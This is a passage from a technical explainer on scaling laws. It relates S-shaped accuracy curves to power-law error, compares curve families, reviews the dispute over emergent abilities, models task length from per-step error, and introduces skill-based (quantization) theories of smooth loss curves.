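γ is small far to the right of the midpoint, so 1 + γ is close to one and the reducible error is very nearly (ε₀ − ε∞)(M/x)^b, a power law with exponent b. This approximation is too high by a fraction γ, which is 10% when γ is 0.1 and 1% when γ is 0.01. An S-shaped curve for accuracy and a power law for error can therefore be the same function, so finding one in a set of measurements is not evidence against the other.

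The simplest case is a test where guessing scores nothing and every question is sound, so chance accuracy and the floor are both zero. The ratio of distance covered to distance remaining is then accuracy divided by error, which is the odds of a right answer. The logistic curve means that these odds grow as a power of compute. With b = 0.5, a hundred times the compute multiplies the odds by ten. If the odds start at 1 to 100, accuracy rises from about 1% to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% with successive hundredfold increases in compute. When almost every answer is right, the odds are close to one divided by the error rate, so the error rate falls as a power law. Accuracy rises as a power law when almost every answer is wrong, because the odds are then close to the accuracy itself. This steady growth can look flat at the left-hand end of an S-curve, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is invisible on an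 axis that runs to 100%.

Villalobos (2023), in *Scaling laws literature review*, extends the formula to two resources by replacing βx^c with the sum A/N^a + B/D^b. The left-hand side always falls when error falls, so the division of compute that minimises error also minimises this sum. Finding the best division under the joint law of Hoffmann and colleagues means minimising the same sum, so adding a chance level changes the shape of the curve but not the best division of compute. At that division, the sum falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of ab/(a + b).

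### One curve on four plots

Suppose a four-choice test has a chance error of 0.75 and an error floor of 0.05, and the exponent c is −0.5. The last column of this table is accuracy's distance above chance divided by its distance below the ceiling.

| Compute, relative to midpoint | Accuracy | Error rate | Reducible error | Covered ÷ remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 25.7% | 0.743 | 0.693 | 0.01 |
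| 1/100 | 31.4% | 0.686 | 0.636 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.400 | 0.350 | 1 |
| 100 | 88.6% | 0.114 | 0.064 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 0.057 | 0.0069 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 94.9% | 0.051 | 0.0007 | 1,000 |

Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute forms an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat near 25%, steepest at 60% and flat again near 95%, and it looks the same when rotated 180 degrees. A reader of this plot would probably conclude that little changes once compute exceeds 10,000 times its value at the midpoint.

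When the raw error rate is plotted with both axes logarithmic, the curve is flat near 75%, falls, and flattens again near 5%. The falling part has no straight stretch from which to read the exponent, because the curve starts to flatten towards the floor before it is clear of the flattening near chance level. It is steepest at about 15 times the midpoint, where the error rate is 19% and the slope is only −0.29. In general, the steepest slope is −b multiplied by (√ε₀ − √ε∞)/(√ε₀ + √ε∞), so it comes close to −b only if the floor is tiny compared with the chance error rate. With a floor of 0.1%, it would reach −0.46.

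Subtracting the floor before taking logarithms removes the flat stretch at the bottom of the error curve. Reducible error starts flat at 0.70, bends around the midpoint and then falls along an increasingly straight line. Its slope at any point is −b times the share of the distance from chance to ceiling that accuracy has covered. The slope is −0.25 at the midpoint, −0.45 at a hundred times the midpoint and −0.495 at ten thousand times. The change between the last two rows of the table is as easy to see on this plot as any other, since reducible error falls almost exactly tenfold between them.

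The logarithm of the last column, called the log-odds between chance and ceiling, forms a straight line all the way when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Its base-10 values for the table's rows are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, a rise of half a unit for every tenfold increase in compute.

The lines on those two plots are straight only if the assumed floor is correct. With an assumed floor of 0.04 in this example, the reducible error at 10,000 times the midpoint would appear to be 0.017 instead of 0.0069, and the line would seem to flatten out. With an assumed floor of 0.06, the reducible error there would be negative, so it would have no logarithm.

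The S shape also depends on the logarithmic scale for compute. On an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal amounts of compute, this curve rises steeply from the start and bends downwards throughout, because the long flat section on the left is compressed into a narrow strip next to the axis. Differentiating the logistic formula twice with respect to x shows that an inflection appears on an ordinary scale only if b is greater than one. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) looked for inflections on ordinary axes and proved that a power law with a floor cannot have one. They did find one in a small transformer trained to add four-digit numbers. Its error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples. This improvement is sudden in a stronger sense than an S on a logarithmic axis, which even a very gradual process can produce.

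### Why progress can look logarithmic

Researchers often report that a score improves "logarithmically", meaning that each tenfold increase in some resource adds the same number of points. A logistic curve can produce this pattern over a limited range because its middle is nearly straight when the resource is plotted on a log scale. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the score would eventually pass 100%. At the midpoint, the curve's slope in points per tenfold increase is about 0.58 × b × (ceiling − chance), which is 20 points for the curve in the table.

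Over a thousandfold range centred on the midpoint, accuracy climbs from 36% to 84%, and a straight line between those two values stays within about two points of the curve. On a test of 500 questions, chance alone moves a single score by about two points. Someone whose models all fell within that range would see a straight line and couldn't tell that it was part of an S. Extending the line in either direction would be a mistake, because it reaches 100% at about 290 times the midpoint, where the curve is at 91%, and zero at about 1/4,800 of the midpoint, where the curve has levelled off at about 26%.

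A power law with a small exponent can also look like logarithmic improvement, even when the curve isn't S-shaped. If the exponent b is 0.05, the bend becomes obvious only after several tenfold increases in scale.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a study by the Chinese company ByteDance, plots AI agents' scores, averaged over many tasks, against the hours they spend working on a task rather than against training compute. A straight line in log time had a root-mean-square error of 0.72 points on a 100-point scale, and a logistic curve had an error of 0.39. The straight line fits clearly worse, but most readers of a chart would accept an error of less than one point. *EdgeBench* also notes that studies of how answers improve with extra computation often report "local log-linear trends", which are straight only over a limited range.

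The steepness formula also shows how much compute a full S spans. Going from a tenth of the way up to nine tenths raises the ratio in the last column of the table from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes 81^(1/b) times as much compute. That is about 6,600 times as much if b = 0.5, and more than a trillion times as much if b = 0.15, the approximate exponent for loss in Hoffmann's law. So if accuracy on a test climbs most of the way within three or four tenfold increases in compute, its error rate must have a much larger exponent than language models' loss does.

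Chance level matters much less for loss. If an untrained model starts at 10.8 nats and the floor is 1.7, a model at 3 nats is 86% of the way to the floor. If loss followed a logistic curve, the slope on the log-log plot of reducible loss would by then be 86% of its final value. Most models in scaling studies are on the right-hand part of the curve, where including a chance level makes almost no difference. This fits Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' finding that formulas with and without a chance level predicted loss about equally well for language models with about 17 million to 1 billion parameters.

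### Lopsided curves

A logistic curve assumes that accuracy rises from chance and approaches the ceiling with the same exponent, b. To the left of the midpoint, the distance above chance grows as x^b, and to the right, the distance to the ceiling shrinks as x^(−b). Under this assumption, if models are slow to rise above chance on a test, they must be equally slow to approach the ceiling. There is no obvious reason for this to hold, because the rise from chance depends on the easiest questions and the approach to the ceiling depends on the hardest.

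The constant α in the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues relaxes the symmetry. Write p for the distance below the ceiling and q for the distance above chance. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

ln p − α ln q = ln β − b ln x

As ln x increases, q rises at some rate s and p falls at the same rate. Differentiating gives s/p + αs/q = b, so accuracy rises at the rate

s = b/(1/p + α/q)

If α = 1, the rate is b times the product of the two distances, divided by their sum. Progress is therefore slow near chance, where q is small, and near the ceiling, where p is small. In general, the rate is highest where q/p = √α, so the inflection is a fraction √α/(1 + √α) of the way from chance to the ceiling. That is one third of the way if α = 1/4, half if α = 1, and two thirds if α = 4. If α = 0, the inflection is at chance level, so there is no S. The right-hand tail is a power law with exponent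 b in every case. On the left, accuracy rises from chance level as x^(b/α), so the start is abrupt if α is small and drawn out if α is large.

An earlier formula has a fixed asymmetry built into it. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, began with the same sum of three terms that Hoffmann and colleagues later fitted to language models: one for data, one for parameters and a constant. They noticed that this sum, S, grows without limit for very small models or datasets, and wrapped it in an "envelope" that keeps it below chance level:

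ε = ε₀ S/√(S² + η²)

The constant η determines where the curve bends. When S is much larger than η, the error rate ε is close to ε₀, its value at chance level. When S is much smaller than η, ε is close to ε₀S/η, which is a power law with a floor. Near chance level, the gap between ε and ε₀ is proportional to 1/S², so the exponent for accuracy's rise from chance is twice the exponent for its approach to the ceiling.

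That factor of two comes from the square root, not from any finding about neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues called their treatment of the transition "solely a convenience one" and said other shapes might do as well. They used this envelope to fit results from six image datasets and three language datasets, each with 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data. The fitted values were off by less than 1% on average, with a standard deviation below 5%.

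The shape of the bend can matter, though. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021) examines pruned networks, from which researchers have deleted the connections with the smallest weights. Plotted against the share of weights remaining, on log-log axes, the error rate had a low plateau for lightly pruned networks, a high plateau for heavily pruned ones, and a straight stretch between them. The 2019 envelope bent in the wrong way and visibly missed the measurements. A new formula, with a similar bend at each end of the straight stretch, was off by less than 2% on average over more than 4,000 networks. Rosenfeld lists the use of one bend shape for both ends as a weakness and suspects that treating them separately would remove some of the remaining error.

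### Broken power laws

Caballero and colleagues took a formula from astrophysics that joins several power laws end to end. With a single join, or "break", it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f)

Here a is the floor and d is the position of the break. On a log-log plot of y − a, the slope is −c₀ well before the break and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, with small values giving a sharp corner. Each further break adds another bracketed factor with three new constants.

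The formula includes a plateau at chance level when c₀ = 0 and b equals the chance error minus the floor. The curve's distance from chance level then grows as x^(1/f) at small x, and its distance from the floor shrinks as x^(−c₁) at large x, so the two tails have separate exponents. If c₁f = 1, the exponents are equal in size and the formula is exactly the logistic curve. If c₁f = 1/2, it is exactly Rosenfeld's envelope for a single resource and no floor. The product c₁f affects the tails in the same way as α in the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, although the two curves differ slightly in the middle unless both quantities equal one.

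Broken power laws can also describe curves that the other formulas cannot. If c₁ is negative and large enough, error rises after the break, and with a further break it can fall again, as in "double descent", where a larger model is temporarily worse than a smaller one. A broken power law has six constants with one break and nine with two. Caballero and colleagues note that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. In 2023 Villalobos considered these two families the best available for the bends at either end of a power law, but noted that the broken power law needs significantly more parameters. A fair comparison would test how well each predicts points left out of the fit.

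### S-curves without a power-law tail

Several other S-shaped curves used in statistics look much like the logistic. In the formulas below, y is a model's accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1.

The probit curve is y = Φ((ln x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It would arise if each question had a compute threshold above which models answer it correctly, and the logarithms of those thresholds were normally distributed. It is symmetric, like the logistic, but its distance to the ceiling shrinks faster than any power law, so its line on the log-log plot of reducible error keeps getting steeper.

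The Gompertz curve is y = exp(−(k/x)^g). When x is large, the distance to the ceiling is approximately (k/x)^g, which is a power law. When x is small, the curve is flatter than any power law, so accuracy seems to stay at chance before rising suddenly. The curve's inflection point is 37% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

The Weibull curve, y = 1 − exp(−(x/k)^g), is the Gompertz curve rotated by 180 degrees. It rises from chance level as a power law and then approaches the ceiling exponentially fast, with its inflection 63% of the way up. It arises naturally from independent attempts at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − r)^n, which is exponential in n.

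To compare the tails, fit each curve to the example in the table above, so that all of them pass through 60% at the midpoint with the same slope there. At a tenth of the midpoint and at ten times the midpoint, they still agree to within four points. Further out they separate (all figures are in percentage points):

| Curve | Above chance at 1/10,000 of midpoint | Above chance at 1/100 | Below ceiling at 100 times | Below ceiling at 10,000 times |
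|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.69 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0.69 |
| Probit | 0.14 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.14 |
| Gompertz | under 0.001 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Weibull | 1.7 | 8.6 | 1.8 | under 0.001 |
| Broken power law with c₁f = 1/2 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 1.9 |

The differences in the last column would hardly show on a chart of accuracy, but they are large relative to the errors that remain. At 10,000 times the midpoint, the logistic curve leaves five times as many avoidable errors as the probit, and the Gompertz curve leaves more than twice as many as the logistic.

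Measurements from the middle of the curve do little to show which formula is right. In fits over the agents' working hours, *EdgeBench* reports typical errors of 0.390 points for the logistic, 0.398 for the probit, 0.402 for the Gompertz and 0.404 for the Weibull. The ByteDance team acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish the logistic from the probit, and prefers the logistic because of a theory about how agents build on partial successes. The position of the inflection is more informative than the overall fit, because progress that is fastest 37% or 63% of the way to the ceiling would count against any symmetric curve. But locating the inflection requires knowing the ceiling, and results from models still in the steep part of the curve provide very little information about it.

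## How does a smooth fall in loss turn into a sudden rise in accuracy?

An S-shaped accuracy curve and a power law for error can be the same function, but that does not explain why a test score should follow such a curve while loss falls smoothly. Part of the explanation is the way researchers score answers. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose an answer has k tokens, and the model gets each one wrong with probability e, independently of the rest. Then

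accuracy = (1 − e)^k

For answers of ten tokens, this gives:

| Per-token error, e | Accuracy on whole answers | Error rate on whole answers | k × e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 11% | 0.893 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 60% | 0.401 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.00996 | 0.01 |

Reducing per-token error from 0.5 to 0.2 removes more than half of the wrong tokens but raises accuracy by only 11 points, while reducing it from 0.2 to 0.05 raises accuracy by nearly 50 points.

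When accuracy is close to 100%, the error rate on k-token answers is about k times the per-token error rate e, because answers with two or more wrong tokens are very rare. If e falls with compute C as a power law, aC^(−b), the whole-answer error rate is about kaC^(−b), which is a power law with the same exponent and a prefactor k times as large. To be as reliable on ten-token answers as it was on single tokens, a model needs one tenth the per-token error rate. That takes 10^(1/b) times the compute, or 100 times if b = 0.5.

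The same argument works with loss. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a model that samples its tokens gives a right answer of k tokens with probability exp(−k × average loss). Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, combine this with a power law for loss that has no floor. Their resource is the number of parameters, but with compute the result is

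accuracy = exp(−kaC^(−b))

which is a Gompertz curve. On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves this curve to the right, by a factor of k^(1/b) in compute, without making it any steeper. Longer answers look more sudden because more of the flat left-hand part comes into view. A model that picks digits at random gets a single digit right 10% of the time, but it gets ten digits right only once in ten billion attempts.

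At its steepest, the curve gains about 85 × b percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. With b = 0.15, roughly the exponent for loss on general text, the gain is only 13 points, and raising accuracy from 10% to 90% would take nearly a billion times the compute. With b = 0.5, the same rise would take about 480 times the compute. Exact-match scoring therefore explains a long flat stretch at any exponent, but a steep rise only if loss on the answers falls much faster than loss on ordinary text. That may well happen in arithmetic, where the question fully determines every digit. Accuracy can also rise more abruptly if the model always writes its most probable token, because a small change in probability can make the right token the most probable.

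### When errors are not independent

Real models do not make mistakes independently or at a constant rate, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. With an average per-token error of 0.05 and ten tokens, the formula gives 60%, but the true accuracy depends on where the errors fall:

- If half the questions are so easy that the model makes no errors, and the other half have a per-token error of 0.10, accuracy is 67%.
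- If nine tokens are always right and the tenth is wrong half the time, accuracy is 50%.
- If one slip ruins everything, so that 5% of answers are wrong in every token and the rest are perfect, accuracy is 95%.

Differences between questions matter most where the formula predicts low accuracy. When the average per-token error is 0.2, the formula gives an accuracy of 11%. If half the questions have no errors and the other half have a per-token error of 0.4, the average is still 0.2, but accuracy is 50% and most of the flat stretch of the curve disappears.

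Dependence between errors has much less effect on the right-hand tail. Let W be the share of answers that are wrong. The average answer contains ke wrong tokens, and every wrong answer contains at least one and at most k, so W must be between e and ke however the errors are related. If e falls as a power law, these bounds are parallel lines on a log-log plot, and W must have the same exponent as e in the long run.

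### Competition between answer options

Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. In the usual method for base models, the researcher reads off the probability that the model gives to each option and counts the highest as its choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, break the calculation into steps. It starts with the loss on the right option, which gives that option's probability among all possible continuations. Dividing by the total for the listed options gives its share among them:

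share of right option = p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong 1) + p(wrong 2) + …]

The model scores one if the right option has the largest share of the probability and zero otherwise. Suppose the right option on a four-choice question has a share of 0.4. The model scores one if the other three options have 0.2 each, but zero if one of them has the remaining 0.6. The loss on the right option therefore does not determine the score, even on a single question.

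To find where performance becomes hard to predict, the team tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely each measure of performance tracked training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the measure was the log-probability of the right option. When they divided the right option's probability by the total probability of the listed options, only about 40% did. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The largest drop in this example therefore came when the wrong options entered the calculation, before answers were scored as right or wrong.

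As compute increased, the probabilities that models gave to the right option and to the wrong ones usually rose together. This would be expected if models first learn what kind of phrase could answer a question and only later learn which phrase does. Loss on the right answer can then improve for a long time while accuracy stays at chance. But the link was loose, since for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude.

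These variations do not cancel out over a large test. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is probable enough to compete with the right one, so an average over many questions is little help in predicting the score. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether these predictions would be accurate enough.

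### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 these questions became part of a wider argument about whether large models acquire new abilities without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of cases. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, such as three-digit addition, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing when trained with around 10^22 operations, but far better with 3 to 5 × 10^23.

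At first, larger models seemed unable to solve Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance at every size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause. PaLM, a larger Google model of the same general type, later beat chance when trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations.

The compute needed for a task varied between models. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 training operations for the same arithmetic problems, several times as many as GPT-3. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training text and differences in design might explain this.

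They also considered whether the scoring method caused the jumps. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, loss on the right answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because many of the jumps were on classification tasks. This objection is weak because classification gives no partial credit either, since a model scores only if it rates the right option highest.

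Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. They tested this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth.

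They also wrote more test questions. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a small test can fail to detect a weak ability. On the larger tests, even the smallest models beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, which matches the prediction of (1 − e)^k.

The larger tests are better evidence than the edit distances. Edit distance treats a wrong first digit and a wrong last digit alike, and a model can improve its score just by learning how many digits an answer should have, so smooth progress on that measure may not mean smooth progress at addition. The larger tests kept the original metric and still showed ability in the small models. But with only four models, the largest 26 times the size of the next, the experiment could not rule out a jump at some size in between.

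For other model families, the team relied on published results. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the tasks used those metrics, because popular metrics would account for many cases anyway. As a more direct test, the team rescored tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

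The researchers also created jumps on purpose. Small image networks got steadily better at recognising handwritten digits as they grew, but the improvement looked sudden when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole group of up to ten images right. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore poor evidence of a jump in the model's ability, though the paper explicitly says that this doesn't show emergent abilities are impossible.

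### Thresholds that remain under smooth metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, replied by changing the horizontal axis to pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and scored intermediate checkpoints on twelve tests. On each test, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. Scores improved from the start on eight tests. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then rose gradually.

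Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score can improve even if a model learns nothing about the questions. On a four-choice test, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% has a score of 0.75. Neither model's predictions depend on the question, so only a score below 0.75 shows ability. They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and concluded that only the largest model had beaten the guessing baseline. This conclusion is less certain, because they had to assume how the earlier paper had scaled its scores.

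A threshold in loss becomes a threshold in size or compute. If an ability appears at loss η, and loss follows L = E + aC^(−b), the compute required is

C = [a/(η − E)]^(1/b)

Researchers whose models all have a loss above η can predict when loss will reach η, but they can't tell from their flat test scores that accuracy will start to rise there.

This result is better evidence that the rise is predictable than that it is sudden. Scores turned upwards at the threshold and then climbed gradually. A slight rise could also have begun earlier and gone unnoticed, because chance alone moves a score by about 0.4 points on MMLU's 14,042 questions, and by more on C-Eval, which has fewer than a tenth as many. For GSM8K, the team reported only exact-match scores, so the metric could still explain the upturn there. The threshold of 2.2 is specific to their text and tokeniser.

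Later studies found sharper changes by following individual models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many small transformers to add numbers, varying the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples, and tested them on longer sums than they had trained on. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. A researcher who trains only one model per size may therefore see a jump when one model lands in the low cluster and the next larger one lands in the high cluster. By choosing seeds, the study could produce an abrupt or a smooth curve for the same task.

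*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that chance also plays a part within training. It used Pythia, a set of open language models, in five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. Abilities appeared abruptly and at random times, when a model learned which earlier tokens to use when processing the current one (the attention patterns that the task required). Averaging over many seeds can hide these jumps. Since larger models are more likely to succeed, the average can rise gradually even when every run jumps. This is the opposite of the distortion from an all-or-nothing metric, which can create false jumps.

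Grammar offers a cleaner test of the metric explanation. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured the difference in log-probability between two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. This margin is continuous, with no threshold. For most grammatical rules, it rose over the same part of training as accuracy did. Different rules improved at different times, while overall training loss fell smoothly.

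Not every test shows such behaviour. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found that, on a specially designed set of tests, models switched back and forth between good and bad performance during pretraining. This happened even when the paper measured the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. On ten common datasets, however, performance was stable.

There is also good evidence that models can improve gradually while their scores stay flat. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, note that small models can have indistinguishable accuracy on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves no trend to fit a curve to. They gave models expert-written solutions and measured how well the models predicted each token. Measures of this kind followed smooth power laws during training. A model may therefore learn to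 recognise the right steps well before it can produce a complete solution.

By late 2026, few researchers argued that the choice of metric explains all of the reported jumps or none of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that it explains some but not all. The review points to sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal activity, but leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, had reached a similar view. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that as few as 39% of test tasks scale reliably, and also concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularity but do not remove it.

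A smooth metric is therefore a useful first check on any reported jump. If the jump disappears, the scoring probably caused it, provided the smooth metric measures the same skill. If the jump remains, the next check is to train models with more seeds or at more sizes. Neither check helps much with prediction when every available model still scores at chance.

### From per-step accuracy to task length

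The exact-match formula also applies to long tasks, with steps in place of tokens. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s and solving for H gives

H = ln s / ln p

When s is 50% and the per-step error e = 1 − p is small, H is about 0.69/e. The reachable length is inversely proportional to the error:

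| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10.5 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. If per-step error falls with compute C as C^(−b) and has no floor, the reachable length grows as C^b without limit. If the error rate can't fall below one in a thousand, tasks longer than about 693 steps will succeed less than half the time, however much compute is used. At any per-step accuracy, a user who needs 90% success can attempt tasks only about 15% as long as one who accepts 50%.

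*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests can hide fast progress on long tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that the length of software tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. Under the formula, the per-step error must halve over the same period, so each doubling in task length adds fewer points of per-step accuracy than the last.

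To measure execution separately from planning and knowledge, they designed a simple task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. In each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

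All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. If its per-step accuracy were constant, it would be about 95% at most. Larger models lasted for clearly more turns, although they had little room to improve on a single step.

Accuracy also fell as the task went on, which violates the formula's assumption that p is constant. The team separated two causes by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When they made all the earlier answers correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone caused some of the drop. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and more errors led to a larger drop. A model with its own mistakes in the record becomes more likely to make new ones, an effect the team calls self-conditioning.

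Larger models mostly overcame the first problem. When the record was correct, models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but errors in the record still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering maintained stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

The team then gave models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six words. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better. The last column of this table is calculated from the formula, on the assumption of a constant error:

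| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied per-step error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 0.010% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 0.052% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 0.058% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 0.19% |

On a test of 500 separate steps, the best of these models would make 0.05 errors on average and the worst about one, so most such tests would barely distinguish them. But on the long task, the best model can reach a length 18 times that of the worst.

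Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task of adding numbers as necessary but not sufficient for real work, which is less uniform. A real task may have several good plans, steps of very different difficulty, and mistakes that a model can detect and undo. If a model repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any harm, its effective error rate per step falls from e to e(1 − r), and the reachable length becomes about 0.69/[e(1 − r)]. A model that repairs nine in ten mistakes can therefore handle tasks ten times as long as a model with the same per-step accuracy that repairs none.

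## How can many separate skills add up to a smooth power law?

Abilities can appear abruptly, at different points in training, while the overall loss falls smoothly. One family of theories explains the smooth curve as the sum of many abrupt ones. Predicting text takes an enormous number of separate skills, from closing a bracket to recalling the capital of Mongolia, and a model tends to learn the common ones first. Each new skill lowers the loss slightly. If these reductions shrink in the right way, the overall loss follows a power law.

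### From steps to a curve

Rank the skills from most used to least used, and suppose that a model needs skill k for a share of its predictions equal to

p_k = k^(−(1+α))/Z

Here α is a positive constant, unrelated to the α of earlier formulas, and Z is the sum of k^(−(1+α)) over all k, so that the shares add up to one. This is a Zipf distribution, named after a linguist who found that the frequency of a word falls roughly as a power of its rank. Suppose also that each prediction needs exactly one skill, and that lacking it costs an extra loss of h. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a reducible loss of h times the combined share of all the others. For large n, an integral is a good approximation to that sum:

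reducible loss ≈ (h/Z) ∫ k^(−(1+α)) dk, from n to infinity = h n^(−α)/(αZ)

So the reducible loss falls as n^(−α).

Getting from skills to resources takes one more assumption. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−α). For data, suppose that a model learns a skill once it has seen τ examples of it. With D examples in all, the rarest skill it learns satisfies D × p_n = τ, which gives

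n = (D/(τZ))^(1/(1+α))

Substituting this into n^(−α) shows that the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). The threshold τ changes the prefactor but not the exponent.

Take α = 0.5 and τ = 10, for which Z is 2.61:

| Training examples | Skills learned | How often the rarest learned skill is useful | Predictions that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 1 in 100 | 23% |
| 1 million | 1,140 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3% |
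| 1 billion | 114,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.23% |

With a thousand times the data, the model learns a hundred times as many skills and makes a tenth as many errors, so the exponent for data is 1/3. Storing a hundred times as many skills takes a hundred times the parameters, so the exponent for parameters is 1/2. After a million examples, learning the next skill lowers the share of failed predictions by 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice on a plot of loss, but a test that depended on that skill alone would jump from failure to success.

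Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derived the data law from about the simplest learner possible. It memorises the label of every item it sees and fails on any item that is new, so τ is 1. If item i has frequency θ_i, the chance that it was absent from n training examples and then comes up next is θ_i(1 − θ_i)^n. The expected error is the sum of these terms:

error = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n

Each term in the sum falls exponentially with n, quickly for common items and slowly for rare ones. With Zipf frequencies, the sum is a power law with exponent α/(1+α). With m equally common items, the sum is about e^(−n/m), which is not a power law. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the sum is again a power law, but its exponent is 1, far larger than most measured values. Hutter also notes that models with a fixed, finite number of parameters normally give exponents of 1/2 or 1, and conjectures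 that the smaller exponents seen in practice require data of unbounded complexity.

### Evidence for discrete skills

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this argument into a hypothesis about real networks. It calls the skills "quanta" and assumes that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that training adds quanta in order of usefulness, and that their frequencies follow a power law.

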